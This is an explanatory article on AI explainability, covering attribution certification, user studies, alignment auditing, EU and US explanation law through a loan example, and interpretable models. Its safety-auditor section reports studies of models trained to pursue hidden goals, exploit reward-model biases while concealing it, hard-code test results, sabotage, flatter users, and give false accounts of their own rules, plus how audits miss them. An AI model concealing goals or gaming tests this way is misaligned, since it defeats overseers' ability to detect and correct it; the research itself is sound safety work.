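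The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. If the explanation fails in 1% of the box, 500 random queries have a 99.3% chance of including a failure. If it fails in only 0.001% of the box, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Dhurandhar and colleagues improve the odds by sampling more heavily near the worst points found so far, but this can still miss a small enough region of failures.

For text, a region can consist of different subsets of the words. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep only the features that an attribution ranks highest, then add back a few others at random and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but with three more parts it saw a coral reef. If the prediction survives $N$ random additions,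 then with confidence $1 - \delta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all such additions would change it, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

59 queries are enough for 95% confidence and a share of 5%, regardless of the model's size. Jin and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The method certifies that the prediction is stable around the selected words, but not that those words explain it.

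A stronger guarantee would be that the selected words lead to the same prediction in every text that contains them. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is often impossible. The one-word review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so even selecting the whole of the first review doesn't guarantee a positive prediction. The researchers found such conflicts in nine of ten datasets of texts, molecules and proteins. In a standard set of film reviews, 21% of the texts appeared inside another text with the opposite label, though that figure is inflated because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences. Forms with a fixed set of fields, such as loan applications, avoid this problem because one complete form can't contain another.

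Certifying a model's predictions does not remove the need to certify its explanations, as *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues. The paper includes a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that the researchers had adapted to predict how widely people forward Telegram posts. The prediction certificate also became less reliable in that test, as its coverage fell from 88.6% to 81.1% on later data.

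### How far the theorems apply to language models

Neither Günther nor Bilodeau and their colleagues tested a language model, and their theorems fit text awkwardly because a word cannot be increased by 0.1. A user is more likely to ask what happens when a word is removed, and that question has a finite number of answers.

In this respect, real models are much more regular than the worst case. An interaction is the extra effect of words appearing together, beyond the effects of the smaller groups among them. In the invented sentiment model from earlier, "good" alone contributes +0.6, and "not" and "good" together contribute a further −0.9. These two numbers reproduce all eight scores for "not very good" and its parts to within 0.1.

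Several groups have found similar patterns in real language models. *SPEX* (2025) reports that a small number of interactions often drive a model's output, and that scores for single words miss them. In the phrase "never fails", for example, "never" and "fails" each get a positive score, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that important large interactions usually contain important smaller ones, which lets a library find them with fewer queries. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3–5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs for all masked versions of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that only a few interactions were strong in models including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B.

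This is good evidence that a compact explanation of one prompt can be accurate if it includes interactions. Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations, so an explanation that uses 3–5% of them contains 31 to 51 numbers, while an ordinary attribution contains ten. But the evidence covers only versions of the same prompt with words missing, so it doesn't show that the same interactions would predict the model's answer to a new prompt.

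A model's weights determine its output for every input, so methods that examine them can in principle prove general statements that no set of scores for one output could support. In practice this is very hard. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The model was about the size of GPT-2, but Somani first had to remove some operations and replace attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, with short programs. The proof therefore applies only to the modified model and those prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

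## Do explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation's faithfulness to the model doesn't show whether it helps people. A loan officer trying to catch a bad refusal might get no help from a perfectly faithful explanation and some from a rough one. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare people who do a task with explanations to people who do it without them. Such studies are uncommon in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

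### Developers

In 2020 Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted the outputs of SHAP and InterpretML too much and misread them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% said that explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. But 44.1% of all respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which favours plausible explanations. The tools may well have helped these people, but their reports are weak evidence of it, because someone who trusts a tool too much will also say that it helped.

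A fairer test needs cases where someone knows what caused the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found thousands of them by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

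A second AI agent then took the place of an engineer, reading a conversation and a proposed edit and judging whether the edit would change the behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not help. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These changes were all small enough to be chance. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases.

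A developer who can run the model doesn't need such predictions, since renaming the inputs and running it again gives the answer. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 of these experiments, cost about $1–2 in model fees. The negative result matters more for questions that editing the inputs can't answer, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The result isn't evidence against activation patching or steering, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because those methods come close to running the experiment itself.

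Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. The natural language autoencoder, for example, had given researchers a hypothesis about why an early Claude model answered English prompts in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described that case and three others to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that developers of language models seldom lack hypotheses and mostly need help finding out which one is right.

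### Decision-makers

Bob's loan officer can go wrong by overruling good advice or by following bad advice. Suppose the bank's model recommends approval or refusal and is right in a share $p$ of cases. If the officer follows right advice with probability $a$ and overrules wrong advice with probability $b$, the share of correct decisions is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

These invented figures show two ways in which explanations could change the result:

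| | Follows right advice | Overrules wrong advice | Correct decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Explanations that make the officer more trusting | 95% | 20% | 80% | 57.5% |
| Explanations that help the officer tell right from wrong | 90% | 70% | 86% | 80% |

In the second row, the officer catches fewer of the model's errors, but accuracy still rises if the model is good. Researchers who test only an accurate model and measure only accuracy could therefore mistake blind trust for a benefit.

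Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment whose result resembles the third row. Senoner and colleagues (2024) studied radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced it than when it did not. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

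Hatherley and colleagues reply to critics who call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they only approximate what a model does. They accept that the explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgement. An approximate explanation can similarly give a doctor a functional understanding of a system, meaning a working grasp of how it behaves. They cite Wang and Yin (2021), who found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in its input. They add that a doctor can combine an explanation with information about the system's design and reliability to justify a decision.

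Hatherley and colleagues also report evidence that explanations can fail to help people or even make their decisions worse. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce automation bias (the habit of following a machine instead of checking) and sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people working with an AI system sometimes did worse with explanations than without. According to Eiband and colleagues (2019), even explanations with no real content can produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues respond that human explanations are often biased too, and that developers can reduce the risk, for example by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

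The defence shows that an approximate explanation can help people, but not how often it does. Much may depend on whether the user can check the explanation. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung and decide whether it contains a lesion, even if the highlighting is a poor guide to the model's calculation. A loan officer who reads that Bob's postcode lowered his score has no similar way to check. Wang and Yin's finding may not apply to language models either, since the agent that tried to predict Gemma's mistakes had a similar task and gained nothing from its tools.

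### Safety auditors

A safety auditor looks for behaviour that a model's developer would not want and that the model may conceal. Researchers test auditing tools by planting such a behaviour and asking people or AI agents to find it.

For one game in which teams try to find a model's hidden goal, Anthropic researchers invented an academic paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about the paper, then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal.

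In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents later replayed the game. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic credits both the interpretability tools and the data search. It also warns that it developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may not be typical.

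The sparse autoencoder in that experiment helped only if its own training data included the invented documents, so it may have been an indirect way of searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with tools trained on general text. The sparse autoencoder no longer reliably helped, but the natural language autoencoder did, and agents could win with it even without access to the training data. Its success depended on the layer, however, and the text from versions trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without any interpretability tool, and adding the autoencoder did not help.

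AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. In each run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
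| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

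Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Where they did help, other tools usually helped too. For example, the chat-only agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The agent detected it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two prompting tools.

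Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had good evidence but failed to use it. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have done more with the same features.

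An auditor can also just ask a model to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured what tools add to that. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten input fields. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false rule, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others:

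| What the agent saw | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
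| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Asking worked best when the model was truthful and backfired when it was not. Gradient methods gave a modest gain in both cases because their scores depended strongly on whether a field was part of the hidden rule, while the other tools' scores barely did. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that took a majority vote among all the decision trees consistent with the ten examples. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, level with relevance patching, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules.

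Tests with planted behaviours probably overstate how well the tools work. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake, such as the names `max` and `min`, is already in the prompt and doesn't stand out. The tools are still improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved results on auditing tasks by letting the autoencoder use several layers and positions at once and by reducing its false claims. They also found that training it for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

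False alarms also matter, because someone has to investigate each one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined 32 medical models by sending them inputs and reading their predictions, without access to their internals. It found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones, but the researchers had not trained those three models to conceal the sabotage.

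The evidence most strongly supports using explanations as leads that the user can check, whether by looking again at an X-ray, rerunning an edited prompt or searching the training data. It gives much less support to using an explanation to decide whether to trust a single output, since explanations can also make people trust wrong outputs. Using the tools to conclude that a model has no problems is riskier still. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, agents missed the planted behaviour in 78% of runs, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

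## Can an explanation hold an organisation to account?

A bank that refuses Bob a loan may have a legal duty to explain why. The explanation can hold the bank to account only if Bob or a court can use it to challenge the decision, and someone can check whether it is true. European and American laws differ in what the bank must tell him, and none requires SHAP or any other specific explanation method.

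### A refused phone contract

The leading European case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

Her claim rested on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect people. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that only calculates scores can't avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to its client. According to *How much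 information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had just refused her because of poor credit standing. In October 2019 an Austrian court found the explanation inadequate. The company added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what information she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. It also included the scores the same formula had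 produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be short and clear enough to meet this standard. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

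The word "actually" matters for explanation software. If Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting did not describe the calculation behind the refusal, it did not explain the refusal, however clear it was. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company would have to explain why the two results differed.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. In practice, this leaves much of the checking to the authority or court rather than the customer. The judgment came more than five years after CK's first win, and the case still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

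### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, official online text, AI Act Service Desk).

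Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Bob even if a loan officer read the model's recommendation and then signed the refusal. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc, written before the Act became law, argued that this restriction would limit the right's practical effect.

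Article 13 of the Act requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, quote a stricter draft from June 2023, which would have required makers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable. The final Act has milder wording, closer to the original 2021 proposal. Article 13 may help the bank understand its model, but it doesn't entitle Bob to anything.

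In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, partly because technical standards were late. These provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Those uses include creditworthiness assessment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT.

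When Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until the end of 2027. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. On a literal reading, Bob has no Article 86 right in December 2026, and may not have one later if the bank keeps its old model. For now, the GDPR gives him a firmer basis for asking for an explanation.

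American lenders have a much older duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Writing that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

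### Bob's SHAP list

Suppose the bank's model gives points for four inputs, adds them up and recommends approval at 600 or more. Bob gets 560. The bank runs SHAP, which shows how each input moved his score away from an average. The bank could use the average for all applicants (620) or for those who only just passed (605).

| Bob's data | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
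|---|---|---|
| Credit history of 14 months | −35 | −10 |
| Postcode | −20 | −30 |
| Income of £30,000 | −15 | −15 |
| No late payments | +10 | +10 |
| Total | −60 | −45 |

Both columns are correct. A letter based on the left column would give a short credit history as the main reason, and one based on the right would give his postcode. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons as ways to choose the principal reasons, so an American lender could name either reason first and follow the rule. For a model that adds up points, the two comparisons are the same calculation as SHAP with two different baselines.

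Neither column shows Bob what would get him the loan. Suppose a third of the applicants in each group earn at least £34,000, and the model gives them 45 points more for income than everyone else. With £4,000 more income, Bob would score 605 and pass. If he instead built up a credit history worth the average number of points, he would gain 35 and still fail, with 595. The left-hand column ranks credit history as the biggest problem, but of these two changes, only the rise in income would get him the loan. The bank has to rerun the model with different data for Bob to find this out, which would also produce the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested. Dhar and colleagues similarly recommend giving the people affected by a decision counterfactuals rather than attribution scores.

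The SHAP list supplies part of what each rule requires:

| Rule | What the rule requires | What the list supplies | What the list omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How the company actually used Bob's data to reach the result | The inputs and their contributions | How the score led to the refusal, and what would have changed it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Some of the main elements | Whether the officer could overrule the model, or tried to |
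| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that helps the bank interpret the output | One possible aid | The system's error rates and intended use |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Candidates for those reasons | Why the bank chose one comparison group over the other |

The list also doesn't show whether the bank is allowed to use postcodes. If most people in Bob's district belong to an ethnic minority, a penalty for the postcode may be unlawful discrimination, depending on how the bank justifies it. The −20 gives Bob's lawyer a reason to ask, but answering the question requires figures for many applicants and an account of why the bank included postcodes.

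Someone also chose 600 as the pass mark. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers must trade one kind of error against another. A lower mark would mean more loans to people who default, and a higher one would mean more refusals of people who would have repaid. If the bank compares Bob with all applicants, SHAP calculates the same contributions for him whether the mark is 550 or 650, although at 550 he would have got the loan.

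### The bank chooses the explanation

A developer who explains a model to find a bug has no reason to prefer a false answer. But if Bob is thinking of suing, the bank would rather write to him about his credit history than about his postcode, and the left-hand column lets it do so without lying.

A 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues focuses on this conflict of interest. The party that owes the explanation also chooses the method, the settings and the baseline, and there is usually no agreed correct answer to compare the result with. With three methods and four baselines, the bank could choose from 12 explanations before changing any other setting, and Bob would see only one. Günther and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as showing that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to mislead.

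Lawmakers left much of this choice to the companies. Nannini, Balayn and Smith reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK in *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) and found that they relied on coarse notions of explanation. They argued that the GDPR's wording set no minimum for the type or quality of an explanation, and so risked giving people the illusion of a remedy. The 2025 judgment partly filled that gap by requiring an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but it doesn't specify which baseline a bank should use.

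The conflict of interest doesn't mean that banks usually mislead people. A bank loses money if it misunderstands its own model, and it risks a penalty if a regulator catches it in a false statement. But Bob can't tell an honest choice of baseline from a convenient one. If a rule made the bank choose its method and baseline in advance, publish them and use them for every applicant, the bank couldn't pick the most convenient reason case by case. It could still choose a baseline that tended to keep postcodes out of its letters.

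Günther and colleagues go further and find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could satisfy Article 86. They base this on their proof that such explanations may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other inputs. This is a good reason not to give a list of SHAP values as the whole answer. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a single decision, and a bank could describe both without running an explainability library.

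### Checking explanations from outside

Bob might work with other refused applicants, or a consumer group might collect their letters. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed, outside auditors like these may need far more cases than they could realistically collect, especially when the model uses many inputs.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the bank states that its explanation of Bob's refusal also predicts its decisions for similar applicants, but the explanation is wrong for 5% of them. An auditor who checks 59 similar applicants has a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.05. If a share $\lambda$ of all applicants count as similar, the auditor has to collect about

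$$n = \frac{59}{\lambda}$$

cases to find those 59. Suppose the model uses 20 inputs, all independent and evenly spread, and that "similar" means falling within a certain part of the range of every input:

| Part of each input's range that counts as similar | Share of applicants who are similar | Cases the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | About 490 |
| 70% | 0.08% | About 74,000 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | About 62 million |

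A consumer group might manage 490 cases, but not 62 million, which is more than the population of Spain. The true numbers would often be lower, because applicants who share one trait, such as a high income, tend to share others. But the calculation assumes that the bank has stated which applicants the explanation covers. A typical SHAP list contains no such statement and no prediction about anyone else, so the auditor has no claim about other applicants to disprove.

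Data protection is a further obstacle. The expert in CK's case wanted her to see other people's scores for this purpose, but the Court ruled that the company must first submit such data to an authority or court.

Permission to run the model is far more useful to an auditor than a large number of explanations. The auditor can invent 59 similar applicants and run them through the model instead of waiting for real ones, even in the case that would otherwise need 62 million letters. The invented applicants have to be realistic, and 59 queries can still miss an error that affects very few people.

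The three papers behind these results are not independent opinions, because Bordt, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg all co-wrote the one by Günther and colleagues. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on their views about regulation, though.

### Spotting mistakes and starting an appeal

Consumer groups still want explanations, for good reasons. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that people who don't know why a company refused them can't detect a mistake or decide whether to complain. It proposes that people first ask for an explanation, then report any sign of a breach to the authority that enforces the AI Act. It also calls on companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

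The argument is strongest for mistakes that a person can recognise. Suppose Bob's letter mentions two late payments, but he has always paid on time. The bank may have confused him with someone else, and he can prove the mistake with his bank statements. He doesn't need to know whether the late payments lowered his score by 20 points or 40. CK also benefited from an explanation that seems to have been wrong. It made her look creditworthy even though she was refused, which was evidence that the company had not told her how it reached its decision.

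But a letter that lists only the main reasons might leave out the false late payments because they ranked fifth. Bob has a better chance of catching the error if the bank sends him all the data it used about him. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles him to a copy of his data, and the bank can produce one without explainability software.

BEUC also wants an explanation to let people discover that a company used biased data, failed to validate its system or had no effective human oversight. An attribution can't reveal any of these. BEUC is campaigning for a stronger right, and its paper gives no figures on how often explanations lead to successful complaints. Its proposal makes most sense if the explanation only has to give Bob grounds for a complaint, and the authority then uses its own powers to collect the evidence.

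### Evidence from records and tests

In Bob's case the authority should start with the decision log. A useful log records his data as the model received them, the model version, the score, the pass mark and what the loan officer did. The authority can use it to check the bank's staff as well as its software. If an officer confirmed 400 refusals in an eight-hour day and reversed none, the officer spent an average of 72 seconds on each, and the bank would struggle to claim that a human had seriously reviewed them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this requirement is among those postponed to December 2027.

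With the log and a saved copy of the model, the authority can test Bob's case directly. Replacing his postcode with one typical of applicants who just passed would add 30 points and bring him to 590, which is still a refusal, but another postcode might bring him to 605. The result therefore depends on the comparison chosen, as it does with SHAP. However, the authority can try every postcode and report how many would have led to approval, so the bank no longer decides which comparison Bob sees.

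Only tests that compare groups can show whether the model disadvantages people in Bob's position. Suppose the authority runs the model on 10,000 past applications, and it approves 60% of applicants from the ethnic majority and 42% from a minority. Every refusal letter could be accurate without revealing this gap. The gap might reflect differences in income, so the authority asks the bank to train a second model without postcodes. If that model approves 54% of the minority applicants and predicts defaults just as well, the bank will find it hard to justify using postcodes. The comparison between the two models is imperfect because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

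To run such a test, the bank needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias. It extends the same permission to other AI systems, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that it creates no obligation to look for bias in them. A company using such a system can therefore skip the test unless another law requires it.

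Design records can show who decided to include postcodes, what they expected to gain and which alternatives they tried. McDermid and colleagues argue that the people who chose the training data should be able to explain that choice, for example by showing that the data were balanced by gender or race. The bank writes these records itself, so they share some of the weakness of its explanations. But a document dated before the refusal is harder to tailor to Bob's complaint than an explanation the bank computes afterwards.

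An auditor may also ask for the model's weights. For a language model, these would allow gradient and activation methods, but those methods mostly produce leads that the auditor would still have to check. A more basic use of the weights in a dispute is to let the auditor test a copy of the model privately. If the auditor sends test cases to the bank's server instead, the bank can see what is being tested and could answer with a different model. If the log contains a digital fingerprint of the model that scored Bob, the auditor can also confirm that the copy is the same model.

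Authorities already have some of the powers they would need. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The office can also appoint independent experts and fine companies that give misleading answers. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally oversee a bank's credit model. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, it could name only eight countries that had notified the Commission of their official contact point for the AI Act, three of them provisionally.

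## Can models be built so that they need no separate explanation?

If the bank scored Bob with a short scorecard, nobody would have to check whether the explanation matched the model, because the scorecard would be both the model and the explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that gave the same output as the model for every input could replace the model, and any simpler explanation that didn't would be wrong for some inputs. If a simple rule agrees with the bank's network on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes at least one decision in ten, and Bob can't tell whether his is one of them.

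Approximate explanations can still be useful, as they were for the radiologists who caught more errors with highlighted X-rays. But they are hard to defend if a readable model would have worked equally well.

For tabular data with meaningful columns, a readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one. In Rudin's best-known example, three if-then rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as the reoffending tool COMPAS. Nori and colleagues, who built InterpretML, reported a similar result for a readable method that adds up one curve per input. It roughly matched random forests and boosted trees, two opaque methods, on several standard datasets. These results don't guarantee that every table has an accurate readable model, but they are a good reason to require organisations such as banks to look for one.

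Readable models are harder to build for language, because a single token means little without its context. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but replies that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models so that parts of them are readable.

### A model that adds up concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. Just before choosing a token, the model breaks its calculation down into contributions from concepts such as "academic and commercial publishing".

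The team first had to build a library of concepts. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, and software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The team then removed incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts, most of them named by a language model. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text.

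In an ordinary model, the final layer's list of numbers, $h$, goes straight to the step that calculates the logits. Steerling first uses $h$ to work out how active each concept is. It also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, which it learned in order to capture what the named ones miss. If $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the activations of named and unnamed concepts, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are their learned patterns, then

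$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The logit of a token $y$ is $h$ multiplied by that token's weights $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

$$s_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the logit for "publisher" is 5. The publishing concept might contribute 2.5, other named concepts 0.5, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

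The contributions always add up exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the total would be right even if the concepts were nonsense. Training has to make the concepts meaningful. It rewards the model for activating the concepts marked in each passage, and it randomly drops parts of the remainder so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. They compared its average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size, before and after training them to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests:

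| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive. Most people use models that have had instruction training, and after that training Steerling scores about 26% below the average of the five others with scores. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

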